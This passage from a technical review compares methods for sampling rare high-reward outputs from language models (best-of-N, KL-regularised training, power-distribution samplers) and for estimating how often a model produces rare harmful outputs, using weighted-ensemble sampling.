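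In a separate test on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model trained for mathematics, best-of-N briefly had a lower error rate than QAlign. Best-of-N's error rate then began to rise as the number of samples grew towards 4,096, while QAlign's kept falling.

Faria and Smith explain this by showing that best-of-N behaves roughly like a tilt that gets stronger as N grows. For normal scores with standard deviation s, the tilt with the same typical reward is

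λ ≈ [√(2 log N) − (log log N + log 4π) / (2√(2 log N))] / s

With s = 1, this is about 1.9 for 32 samples and 3.1 for 1,024. QAlign keeps λ fixed, so more computation only brings it closer to the same distribution. Best-of-N moves to higher scores as N grows, and the reward model's errors matter more there. Best-of-N and the tilted distribution match only in their typical reward, because the spread of best-of-N's scores shrinks as N grows and the tilted distribution's spread does not.

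For a mixture, Faria and Smith replace N with the expected number of samples from the component that dominates at high scores. This works only if that component is common enough. In the worked example, a batch of 1,000 contains on average 0.1 samples from the high-scoring component, so the logarithm of the expected number is negative and the formula has no real value. Best-of-N will usually return the best sample from the main component until N is around 10,000.

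The experiments therefore give little information about rare regions. Faria and Smith chose λ so that the chain accepted about half of its proposals, and they say this keeps it from getting stuck in one mode. But a chain can accept many proposals while staying among similar answers. On the branch prompt, it accepts every proposal until its first success, which takes about 21 million proposals.

### The optimum of KL-regularised training

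The tilted distribution is also the target of *KL-regularised reinforcement learning*, a common way to train language models. Here p is the reference model, usually the model before this training, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty has weight β = 1/λ.

At the optimum, any two outputs x and y satisfy

p_λ(x) / p_λ(y) = [p(x) / p(y)] × exp((r(x) − r(y)) / β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) uses this ratio to explain why training often makes a model's outputs less diverse. If two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so their relative probability does not change at any β. Mathematics training often gives every correct answer a reward of 1, so the optimum keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among those answers.

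Suppose a model solves a problem by a standard method 10% of the time and by a rare method once in a million. If training eliminates all wrong answers, the rare method becomes ten times as likely, at about one in 100,000, but the standard method is still 100,000 times as common. Weakening the penalty for diverging from the reference model would not change this ratio. Reversing the direction of the divergence, which many researchers expect to preserve diversity, changes the optimum, but two outputs with equal rewards still keep their relative probability as long as the reference model can produce both.

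When rewards differ, the rarer output y catches up with x if

r(y) − r(x) = β (log p(x) − log p(y))

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this on a made-up distribution over 100 tokens. Its two good regions had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, with log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference. According to the formula, the preference should switch at β ≈ 0.132, and in their simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. With a weak penalty, a small difference in reward can outweigh a large difference in probability. At β = 0.001, an output that is 100,000 times rarer under the reference needs a reward only 0.012 higher to become equally likely. At the same β, a reward advantage of 0.1 would make one of two outputs that are equally probable under the reference about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

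A related pattern appears in samples from trained models. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* that the average of log p(x) + λr(x) is nearly constant across large batches from the tilted distribution. At λ = 2, a batch whose average reward is one point higher should therefore have an average log-probability about two lower under the reference model. The proof uses only the form of the tilted distribution, so the trade-off appears whether the high-reward outputs form a rare tail or a separate mode.

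To preserve rare solutions, GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward. Their method, *mode anchored reward augmentation* (MARA), takes all outputs in a training batch that score above a threshold and picks the one with the highest reference probability, z, as an anchor. Every output y above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β (log p(z) − log p(y))

The bonus exactly offsets y's lower probability, so at the optimum all outputs above the threshold are equally likely.

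In one test, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to answer with a random choice of 1 or 2, with equal reward for either. Under the usual objective, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, in most cases 1, which the reference model already preferred. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often. The optimum of the usual objective has the same ratio of 1s to 2s in every run, so runs that settled on different answers cannot all have reached it, and the training process must also have contributed to the collapse.

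On harder tasks the gains were smaller. In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task at the lower of two score thresholds. The number of structurally different groups did not rise. It was 59 with MARA (standard deviation 8) and 67 without it (standard deviation 3), so the method apparently found more molecules of familiar kinds.

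MARA can only reward outputs that appear in a training batch, so it would almost never reward a proof method with a probability of one in a million. It also equalises the probabilities of individual strings rather than regions of text. If one proof method has a thousand times as many acceptable wordings as another, the optimum gives it a thousand times the probability. Taken literally, the target would also favour long-winded proofs, since there are far more ways to write them.

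### Reward guidance in image models

Image generators provide a comparison, although they are a different kind of model. They turn random noise into an image in many small steps, and *reward guidance* adds a push at each step towards images with higher rewards. The exact push depends on the average of e^(λr) over all the images the current state could still become. This average plays the same role as V for text. Computing it exactly takes too much computation, so most methods use a *plug-in estimate* from a few simulated images, often just one.

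Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, prove that this estimate can fail completely at choosing between distant modes. In their example, half of the outputs lie around a positive number and half around its negative, and the reward is lower by R for every negative output. The exact tilted distribution chooses the positive side with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λR)), which is close to 1 for large λR. Plug-in guidance chooses it only half the time, for any finite number of simulated outputs, because it pushes outputs along the slope of the reward, which is flat except for a jump at zero. Best-of-n succeeds if at least one of its n outputs starts from noise that leads to the positive side, which happens with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. In simulations, best-of-4 chose the positive side 93.1% of the time, against a predicted 93.8%.

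With a smooth reward, the plug-in estimate did favour the better mode, so the complete failure depends on the flat reward. Dandapanthula and Boffi also tested FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, on a prompt for a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". A vision-language model estimated the probability that the sign was clearly readable. The average was 0.78 without guidance and 0.63 with guidance based on one simulated image. Taking the best of 16 images raised both to about 0.90, so guidance had no visible benefit when combined with best-of-n selection. Each condition had only 20 images.

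Best-of-n does well here because the good modes are common. To find a mode with a small probability q, it would need about 1/q outputs, as it does for text. A plug-in estimate from a few images would almost certainly miss such a mode too.

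## Reasoning traces sampled from the power distribution

Tilting requires a score for every output, but the power distribution is defined by the base model's probabilities alone. In October 2025, Karan and Du claimed that sampling from it can make a base model reason about as well as one trained with reinforcement learning, without a reward or further training. Other researchers have since built better samplers for this distribution or disputed whether any of the samplers actually draw from it. If the claim held for rare good answers, this kind of sampling could find them without a verifier, but that would require the good answers to also be the probable ones.

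### Likelihood in place of a reward

Reinforcement learning may mostly make a model repeat lines of reasoning it could already produce. One sign is that base models often solve more problems than their trained versions when both get many attempts per problem. Karan and Du reason that if training only sharpens the base distribution, one can define a sharpened distribution and sample from it directly. They choose the power distribution with α = 4.

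Sampling at temperature 1/4 differs from sampling from the power distribution with exponent 4. Low temperature raises each next-token probability to the fourth power and renormalises at every step, whereas the power distribution raises the probability of each whole output to the fourth power and renormalises once. For example, if an output can open with *a*, which has probability 0.4 and only one continuation, or with *b*, which has probability 0.6 and three equally likely continuations, low temperature gives the openings weights of 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so *a* has a 16% chance. The power distribution gives them weights of 0.4⁴ and 3 × 0.2⁴, so *a* has an 84% chance. The power distribution favours openings that lead to a few probable texts over openings that lead to many improbable ones.

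Karan and Du's sampler is a Metropolis–Hastings chain with suffix resampling. It generates a worked solution, or *trace*, in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block it makes ten proposals, each of which cuts the trace at a uniformly random point and rewrites everything after the cut at temperature 1/4. For a MATH500 answer of average length, the sampler generates about nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

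The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one final answer per problem. HumanEval has 164 programming problems with automatic tests, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers. GRPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, used here for training on competition mathematics.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
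|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA Diamond | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling comes close to GRPO or beats it, but much of the improvement is possible with less compute. On MATH500, low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that the Qwen model gains from power sampling. The largest lead over GRPO, 60 points on HumanEval with the Phi model, is mostly due to GRPO training having made that model worse at programming.

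Karan and Du also report pass@k on MATH500. Power sampling beats GRPO at every k above 1, and it beats the base model until the two curves meet at large k. Power sampling therefore seems to find, in fewer attempts, answers that the base model would also have found. There is no evidence in these curves that it solves problems the base model can't.

### How a narrow peak outweighs a broad region

Power sampling relies on the assumption that the probable traces for a problem tend to be correct. Karan and Du support this with results on MATH500, where answers from GRPO and power sampling were more often correct than ordinary samples and had a higher average log-probability per token under the base model. But they compare samplers across the whole benchmark, which doesn't show whether the most probable answer to a given problem is right. They also report the average log-probability per token,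 whereas the power distribution depends on the total log-probability of the trace.

The assumption can fail badly if correct solutions have many wordings. Suppose a region has mass m, spread evenly over n texts. Its weight in the power distribution, before renormalising, is

n × (m/n)^α = m^α / n^(α−1)

which is m⁴/n³ for α = 4. Let 99% of a model's outputs reach the right answer, in a thousand equally likely wordings, while the other 1% are all the same wrong text. The right answer then has weight 0.99⁴/1,000³ ≈ 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the wrong text has weight 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸. The power distribution gives the wrong text 91% of the probability.

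The same formula can favour a rare good answer, but only if that answer has far fewer wordings than the ordinary ones. Suppose a good family of traces has mass 10⁻⁶ and an ordinary family has nearly all the rest. If both have the same number of equally likely wordings, sharpening with α = 4 reduces the good family's share from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²⁴. For the two shares to be equal, the ordinary family would need 10⁸ times as many wordings as the good one.

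The power distribution can make a rare high-reward output more or less likely, depending on how probable the right choice is at each step. On the graded prompt, all 2²⁰ outputs are equally probable, so the power distribution is the same as the base model at every α. Suppose instead that each of the twenty independent choices is right with probability 0.6. The chance of getting all of them right is then about 1 in 27,000 under the base model and 1 in 37 under the power distribution with α = 4. If each choice is right with probability 0.4, the chance falls from about 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Sharpening therefore helps a model that usually makes the right choice but has to make many in a row. Many benchmark problems may be like this. When the choices are independent, as here, low-temperature sampling gives exactly the same distribution as the power distribution.

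The proposals make rare openings even harder to find. If one opening token has a probability of one in a million and another has nearly all the rest, a proposal at temperature 1/4 starts with the rare token about once in 10²⁴ tries. Even if the power distribution strongly favoured text starting with that token, the sampler could not accept such text before proposing it.

### Cutting where entropy jumps

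The samplers can still improve at moving between answers that the base model often produces. Uniform cuts rarely revisit an early choice of method. Entropy-Cut Metropolis–Hastings, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in May 2026, instead places most cuts near likely decisions. It finds them with the entropy of the next-token distribution,

h_t = −Σ p(v | x₁, …, x_(t−1)) log p(v | x₁, …, x_(t−1))

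where the sum runs over all tokens v. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and log 2 ≈ 0.69 when two are equally likely.

Entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision, so the sampler uses the increase in entropy from one position to the next, Δ_t = max(0, h_t − h_(t−1)). It cuts at position t with probability proportional to Δ_t⁴, so a position with twice the increase is sixteen times as likely to be the cut. These probabilities change with the text, so the acceptance rule includes the probability of the same cut in the new text divided by its probability in the old text. This ratio keeps the target distribution unchanged. The sampler already computes the next-token probabilities, so finding the cuts requires no extra model evaluations.

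To test whether entropy marks decisions, Zhou and colleagues generated one solution to each MATH500 problem. They cut each solution at five points from the top tenth of entropy increases and five from the bottom tenth, then rewrote the rest 16 times from each cut. The 16 rewrites produced an average of about ten distinct final answers in the top group (a ratio of 0.63) and seven or eight in the bottom group (0.47). The rewritten texts also differed more from one another in the top group, with a normalised edit distance of 0.287 against 0.216.

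The difference supports the use of entropy, but the bottom group's answers also varied a lot. A rewrite makes every decision after the cut again, so even a cut at an unimportant word can change the answer if enough decisions remain. Earlier cuts leave more decisions, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the cut's position from that of entropy. It also counts different answers without measuring whether they are better, so it cannot show where the chance of success V rises.

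In a second test, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another language model, whether each cut fell at a real decision, such as a choice of algorithm or equation, without showing it which sampler had made the cut. By its labels, 19.6% of the entropy cuts on MATH500 fell at a decision, compared with 5.6% of the uniform cuts. On HumanEval, the figures were 29.0% and 9.3%. Even in the quarter of entropy cuts with the largest increases, only 34% on MATH500 and 51% on HumanEval fell at a decision. The labels are uncertain because they come from a single model.

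Entropy also barely reflects the kind of branch that defines a separate mode. A choice between one nearly certain token and one with probability 2 × 10⁻⁶ has an entropy of about 0.00003. If the entropy just before it is zero, the sampler is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ times as likely to cut there as at an even two-way choice. Common alternatives at the same position, such as synonyms, could raise the entropy and make a cut more likely, but the rewritten text would almost always use one of them rather than the rare token.

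### The reasoning-tree theorem

Zhou and colleagues also prove that entropy cuts can greatly reduce the mixing time. They arrange all possible traces in a tree where most positions allow only one next token. The others, called *branch nodes*, allow at least two. Each trace has T tokens and k branch nodes, with the first at position b.

The theorem makes four simplifying assumptions:

- Under the target distribution, every trace has the same probability to within a factor of e^η.
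- The proposals also give every possible continuation at least roughly its even share.
- Entropy increases only at branch nodes, and by the same amount at each.
- All options at a branch node lead to subtrees of the same shape.

Under these conditions, the sampler with entropy cuts comes within distance ε of the target in at most about e^(2η) k log(1/ε) steps, while uniform cuts need at least on the order of T/b steps. For T = 3,000, b = 30, k = 8 and small η, these bounds are around ten steps for entropy cuts and around a hundred for uniform cuts.

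The proof depends on how often the chain resamples the first decision, because until it does, every trace it visits shares that decision. Entropy cuts fall on each of the k branch nodes with equal probability, so a proposal resamples the first decision and everything after it with probability 1/k. With uniform cuts, this probability is only b/T.

The result depends largely on the assumption that all traces are about equally likely under both the target and the proposals. Under that assumption, a fresh sample is already close to a sample from the target. By the same proof, a sampler that always cut at the first branch node, in effect starting again each time, would need only about e^(2η) log(1/ε) steps. That is k times fewer than with entropy cuts, although each step rewrites more text.

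The assumption also excludes rare modes. If one trace is a million times less probable than an even share, η must be at least 13.8, and the factor e^(2η) in the bound is at least 10¹². The theorem therefore covers movement between common modes, such as two standard proof methods, but gives no useful guarantee about finding a rare one. Zhou and colleagues chose this setting deliberately, noting that if nearly all the probability lies on one trace, every version of the sampler finds it quickly and the choice of cuts hardly matters.

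On real benchmarks, entropy cuts scored higher than uniform cuts in all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks, but many of the gains were small. On MATH500, Phi-4-mini-instruct improved only from 68.7% to 68.8%, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 73.1% to 79.0%. Zhou and colleagues used paired runs to test six of the differences for statistical significance. Two were significant, and in one of the other four, uniform cuts did slightly better. Cutting at decisions therefore seems to help on average, but by much less than one might expect from the theorem.

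### Chains at several powers

Another way to help a chain leave its current line of reasoning is parallel tempering. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, run several chains with different powers α and let neighbouring chains exchange their traces. They call the method Parallel Power Tempering. If x_low is the trace in the chain with the lower power and x_high the trace in its neighbour, the chains accept a swap with probability

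min(1, exp((α_high − α_low)(log p(x_low) − log p(x_high))))

They always accept a swap if the lower-power chain has found the more probable trace. Suppose the powers are 2 and 4. If the lower-power chain's trace is half as probable as the higher-power chain's, the chance of a swap is 1/4, and if it is a hundredth as probable, the chance is 1 in 10,000. The powers must therefore be close enough for the chains to hold traces of similar probability. Theodoropoulos and colleagues adjust them until every neighbouring pair swaps about equally often. Swaps take almost no time because each chain has already computed the probability of its trace.

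The method also corrects an error in Karan and Du's implementation. When that sampler rewrites the end of a trace, it generates only up to the trace's current length, so a trace that becomes shorter can never become longer again. The exact Metropolis–Hastings rule would reject every such shortening because the reverse move is impossible, but the implementation can accept it. Swapping the shortened trace into another chain would not fix this, because the trace would keep its length limit there.

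In one example, the model writes either "a" or an end marker at each position, with probability 1/2 each, and stops after at most two tokens. With α = 2, the power distribution gives the output that ends immediately a probability of 2/3 and each of the two longer outputs 1/6. The faulty sampler eventually produces only one-token outputs, half of them an unfinished "a". Theodoropoulos and colleagues instead let every rewrite run to the full length limit, and the sampler then approaches the correct probabilities. In this example, the error is below 1% after ten steps.

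It is unclear how much this error mattered in practice. Answers from Karan and Du's sampler averaged 679 tokens on MATH500, compared with 600 for ordinary samples, so it did not shorten answers overall.

Theodoropoulos and colleagues report that their method had the best or tied-for-best accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent. The longer single chain generates as many tokens as the tempered version. The separate chains use the same ladder of powers without swaps, and return the trace with the highest total log-probability. AIME contains olympiad-style mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

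| Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Longer single chain | Separate chains | With swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 83.9 | 82.2 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.8 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 57.6 | 60.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 48.1 | 53.5 | 54.9 | – | 58.4 |

A fair amount of the improvement over Karan and Du's sampler comes from using more tokens. With swaps, the sampler scores 1.0 to 3.5 points above the better of the two controls. On AIME, the difference of 1.6 points is one problem out of sixty. But the differences are all positive, and the swaps also helped Qwen3-4B on every benchmark where Theodoropoulos and colleagues made the comparison.

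They suggest that tempering could find better modes exponentially faster than independent samples. This cannot be true of a mode that can only be reached through a one-in-a-million token because, as on the branch prompt, no chain explores more widely than the base model.

### Do the samplers reach their target?

Higher accuracy is not evidence that a sampler has converged, because a search biased toward probable traces could score just as well without sampling from any particular distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (October 2026) that the existing samplers are searches of this kind.

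Talwar and colleagues ran Metropolis–Hastings chains for 400 steps and found that the chains stayed longer at high-probability traces as α increased. The log-probabilities of competing traces differ by tens, and an exact sampler at α = 4 would multiply these differences by four. They conclude that the chain acts like a hill climber, which accepts a new trace if it is more probable and otherwise keeps the old one.

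This description needs a qualification when the proposals are sampled at temperature 1/α, as they are in Karan and Du's experiments. Theodoropoulos and colleagues show that most of the terms in the acceptance rule then cancel, leaving only the product of z_t = Σ p(v | x₁, …, x_(t−1))^α over all positions after the cut. The chance of acceptance is the new trace's product divided by the old trace's, capped at 1. At α = 4, z_t is 1 where one token is certain and 1/8 where two are equally likely. If the traces are otherwise alike, a new trace with one more even two-way choice than the old one therefore has a 1/8 chance of acceptance. The chain is thus more likely to accept traces that pass through few uncertain positions. Such traces usually also have a high probability, and the chain can get stuck on them just as easily.

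Sequential Monte Carlo has a different problem, which is that a few particles can end up with most of the weight. Power-SMC, a version for the power distribution, extends 64 particles token by token and weights them by their powered probabilities. Talwar and colleagues measured how evenly the weight was spread with the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is a particle's weight. It equals 64 if all particles have the same weight and 1 if one particle has all the weight. At α = 4, it fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. The sampler then resampled, but the weights became uneven again, and by the end the particles descended from only six distinct prefixes.

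A particle's log-weight is a sum over its tokens, so the spread of the log-weights grows with every token. On the MATH500 problem that Talwar and colleagues examined, the traces' log-probabilities stayed in nearly the same narrow band for α = 1.5, 2 and 4. If the particles had converged, a higher α should have moved them towards more probable traces.

A third approach estimates how much each possible next token would contribute to the power distribution through its continuations. For each token, it generates several continuations and averages their probabilities, each raised to the power α − 1. If two continuations have log-probabilities of −200 and −220 and α = 4, the first counts e⁶⁰ (about 10²⁶) times as much as the second. The average then depends almost entirely on a single continuation, and the sampler in effect picks the token whose sampled continuations happened to include the most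 probable one.

The samplers' outputs are therefore unreliable evidence of how the power distribution divides its probability between lines of reasoning. Six surviving prefixes cannot represent a hundred common approaches and are even less likely to include a rare one.

### Training a model to match the power distribution

Talwar and colleagues avoid the samplers' problems by training the model. The power distribution is the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning when the reward is β(α − 1) times a trace's log-probability under the base model. Their method, Power-RLOO, trains on this reward, raising α in stages from 1.5 to 4. The trained model then samples in the ordinary way, without a chain or particles.

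The results depended on the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 76.9% and 35.8% with Power-SMC. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct scored 43.6% and 29.2%, compared with 46.6% and 28.0% with Power-SMC. The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into extremely short answers and has no score.

The collapse follows from the target distribution itself. Suppose a short answer has 10 tokens with a probability of 0.3 each, and a full solution has 600 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each. The short answer is about 10²² times as probable. At α = 4, its weight is about 10⁸⁹ times as large, so even an enormous number of different full solutions would have less weight in total. Samplers that fail to converge avoid this problem because they never reach the short answers. Post-training may protect the instruct models by teaching them to write answers of a normal length.

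These results weaken the case for the power distribution as a target, but they don't show how closely Power-RLOO matches it. Its training loss equals the KL divergence from the target minus log Z, where Z is the normalising constant. A lower loss means a closer match, but because Z is unknown, the remaining distance is too. This direction of the KL divergence also penalises missing modes only lightly. A model that perfectly matched one half of the target and never produced the other half would have a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69. The trained model could therefore produce one common line of reasoning and never produce another.

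Training with mild sharpening (α = 1.5) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's pass@k on MATH500 at large k, but at higher α its pass@k declined. Talwar and colleagues take this as a sign that mild sharpening brings out solutions the model rarely samples. The example of twenty choices, each with probability 0.6, shows how this can happen without a separate mode, since sharpening helps when each right choice is likely but the whole sequence is rare.

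### Why the papers disagree about best-of-N

Talwar and colleagues conclude that simple best-of-N reproduces most of the benefit of power sampling, but Zhou and colleagues report that their sampler usually beats best-of-N with the same number of tokens. Both versions of best-of-N choose among the samples by their probability under the base model, without a verifier, so a rare correct answer would need an unusually high probability to be chosen.

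The table compares the tests on MATH500. The scores are percentages, and for best-of-N they are the best result from independent complete samples.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Talwar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Power sampler | Metropolis–Hastings with entropy cuts | Power-SMC |
| Budget for best-of-N | As many tokens as the power sampler used on the same problem | 16 samples |
| Temperature for best-of-N | 1 or 1/4 | 1/4 |
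| Selection rule | Highest average log-probability per token | Highest average or highest total log-probability |
| Power sampler against best-of-N | 78.8 against 75.7 (Qwen2.5-Math-7B); 80.1 against 78.2 (Qwen3-8B-Base) | 70.6 against 67.2 (Qwen2.5-7B); 76.9 against 77.0 (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct); 46.6 against 43.8 (Phi-3.5-mini-instruct) |

The measurements differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. The power sampler beats best-of-N by 2 to 3.5 points in four of the five comparisons. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where low-temperature sampling alone already scores 75.4%, leaving little room for improvement.

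Talwar and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from a modified best-of-N. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the 4 most probable of its 16 partial traces and copies them to replace the others. It scored 70.0%, 76.9% and 45.6% on the three models, within about a point of Power-SMC each time. But the modified method is closer to Power-SMC than to best-of-N because, like Power-SMC, it repeatedly discards improbable partial traces. Its success supports the view that selecting probable traces is enough, without sampling accurately from the power distribution, but doesn't show that independent samples work equally well. On GPQA Diamond, the modified method did worse than ordinary best-of-N on all three models.

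The conclusions are also hard to compare because the papers set different budgets for best-of-N. Zhou and colleagues count every token the chain generates, including those in rejected proposals, and give best-of-N at least as many. With uniform cuts, this would be enough for about nine MATH500 answers of average length. Talwar and colleagues fix N at 16. They used 64 particles to measure effective sample size, and if they did the same in the accuracy tests, best-of-N came close to Power-SMC with about a quarter as many samples. A larger N might have narrowed the gap or given the selection rule more chances to pick a bad answer.

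The selection rule can matter as much as the sampler. Choosing the answer with the highest total log-probability favours short ones, since every extra token lowers the total. For the Qwen2.5-7B base model, choosing by the total gave 62.6%, slightly below a single low-temperature sample, while choosing by the average gave 67.2%. But in Zhou and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B-Base, choosing among low-temperature samples by the average reduced accuracy on MATH500 from 77.6% for a single sample to 74.4%. Repetition may be one reason, since it raises the average probability per token without improving the answer.

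The result also depends on the temperature at which the best-of-N samples are drawn. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on HumanEval, the power sampler scored 58.9%, about ten points above best-of-N at ordinary temperature (49.1%) and about two points below best-of-N at low temperature (61.0%). The two-point difference is not statistically significant.

Theodoropoulos and colleagues provide another such comparison by running separate chains and selecting the most probable of several traces. This method scores within about two and a half points of the version with swaps. Together, the three papers suggest that choosing more probable traces accounts for a large part of the gain and that better movement between traces adds a few points. Apart from a few small sets of olympiad problems, all of this evidence comes from benchmarks where ordinary sampling often succeeds.

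### Majority votes among sharpened traces

*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, August 2026) shows that sharpening can make a majority vote worse even while it makes correct traces more likely. A vote succeeds if the right answer is more common than every other answer, so the result also depends on how the wrong traces are distributed. Zhou and colleagues cite the paper as a limit on combining power sampling with voting.

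Suppose a model reaches the right answer 40% of the time, through four differently worded traces with a probability of 10% each. A single wrong trace has a probability of 22%, and the remaining 38% is spread evenly over a thousand other wrong answers. In a vote over many samples, the right answer wins by 40% to 22%. At α = 2, the right answer's weight is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, the single wrong trace's is 0.22² ≈ 0.048, and the other wrong answers' combined weight is close to zero. The right answer's share rises to 45%, but the single wrong trace's rises to 55%, so its answer wins the vote.

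Voting lowered accuracy in one case that Theodoropoulos and colleagues report, though their results do not show whether this was the cause. With Qwen3-4B on GPQA Diamond, separate chains scored 52.3% using the most probable trace and 48.5% using a vote. With swaps, voting raised the score from 53.6% to 55.1%. In the five other comparisons, voting improved accuracy both with and without swaps. Voting among sharpened traces is therefore often useful, but it would almost never select a rare correct answer, because the most common answer wins.

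## Estimating the chance of rare harmful outputs

A developer who wants to know how often a model will write something harmful needs the value of q itself. The reward is now a score for harm, and A contains the outputs to avoid. Even a very small q can matter. Liu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour with a probability of one in a million could occur thousands of times daily.

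Measuring q is harder than finding one output in A, because the estimate has to account for every part of A that holds a sizeable share of the probability, including parts that are hard to reach.

Studies of this problem also differ in what they let vary. Liu and colleagues fix the prompt and let the output vary, as do Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. By contrast, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, vary the input. Their model always writes its most probable next token, and they estimate the share of random inputs that lead to a given token. (The forecasts from the most vulnerable prompts, described earlier, involve variation in both.)

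### Reallocating samples and carrying the weights

Weighted Ensemble sampling comes from physics, where researchers use it to simulate rare events such as two proteins binding. Liu and colleagues applied it to language models in October 2026. Like sequential Monte Carlo, it copies promising particles. Each particle's weight is the share of the base model's probability that it represents.

1. Start N particles as empty outputs, each with weight 1/N.
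2. Let the base model extend every particle by a fixed number of tokens. The weights stay the same.
3. Compute a reaction coordinate for each particle, and group particles with similar values.
4. Give every occupied group about the same number of places in the next round. Fill a group's places by drawing from its members in proportion to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
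5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the outputs are nearly finished, then extend them to the end and add up the weights of those in A.

Suppose one beginning in a hundred is promising, with V = 1/1,000, and V is zero for the rest, so q = 10⁻⁵. Of 1,000 particles, 10 are promising and 990 are not, and each group gets 500 places. Each promising copy then has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002. When the model finishes every output, the promising group produces half a hit on average, compared with 0.01 from 1,000 ordinary samples. There are 50 times as many hits, each with a fiftieth of the weight, so the average estimate is still 10⁻⁵, but its variance is about 44 times smaller.

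The estimate is unbiased for any grouping. The sum of each particle's weight times its V starts at q, because V equals q for the empty output. Extending the particles doesn't change the sum's expected value, since the average of V over the possible next tokens equals the current V. Copying doesn't change it either, because a group's total weight stays the same and its members are represented, on average, in proportion to their weights. At the end, V is 1 for outputs in A and 0 for the others, so the sum equals the estimate, whose expected value is therefore q. None of these steps depends on the grouping rule, which can change between rounds.

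### When grouping reduces the error

A bad grouping can still make the estimate less precise than direct sampling. Liu and colleagues show that the variance is the expected sum, over all rounds, of two terms:

- extension: Σᵢ wᵢ² uᵢ
- copying: Σ_b (W_b² / n_b) s_b²

In the first, wᵢ is the weight of particle i and uᵢ is the variance of its V after the next extension. In the second, W_b is the total weight of group b, n_b is its number of copies, and s_b² is the weighted variance of V among its members.

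Copying adds no variance if all members of a group have the same V. The extension term is small if the particles whose V is about to change a lot have small weights. In the example, the grouping meets both conditions. If the groups were unrelated to V, half the particles would represent only 1% of the probability, and the variance would be almost twice that of direct sampling.

The formula also shows that no grouping can help on the branch prompt, where success depends entirely on the first choice. The first extension changes V from q to 1 or 0, so uᵢ is q(1 − q) and the extension adds q(1 − q)/N to the variance. This equals the whole variance of direct sampling, and later rounds cannot reduce it. On the graded prompt, the first choice changes V from q to 2q or 0, which adds only q²/N, about a millionth as much.

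A large gain over direct sampling is therefore evidence that V rises gradually. Either a separate mode or a bad reaction coordinate could cause the lack of a gain.

### Harm scores and internal representations

The obvious reaction coordinate is the harm score of the unfinished text. It can be computed without access to the model's internals, but a short beginning may not yet contain anything harmful. Liu and colleagues therefore also use the model's internal representations, the vectors of numbers it computes for each token. Earlier research found that these vectors can predict safety-related properties of a response before those properties appear in the text. The combined method groups particles by the similarity of their representations up to the eighth checkpoint, and by harm score after that.

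The first test used TinyStories-33M, a small language model trained on children's stories, and a classifier that scores toxicity. Each run used 14,336 particles. The gain in the table is the number of direct samples that one particle replaces at equal precision.

| Reaction coordinate | Runs with an estimate of zero | Share of final outputs in A | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 91.2% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
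| Harm score throughout | 5.9% | 97.3% | 0.38 |
| Layer 3, latest token, then harm score | 8.8% | 54.0% | 1.01 |
| Layer 3 and final layer, latest token, then harm score | 5.9% | 53.8% | 2.02 |
| Layer 4, average over tokens, then harm score | 2.9% | 76.7% | 2.16 |

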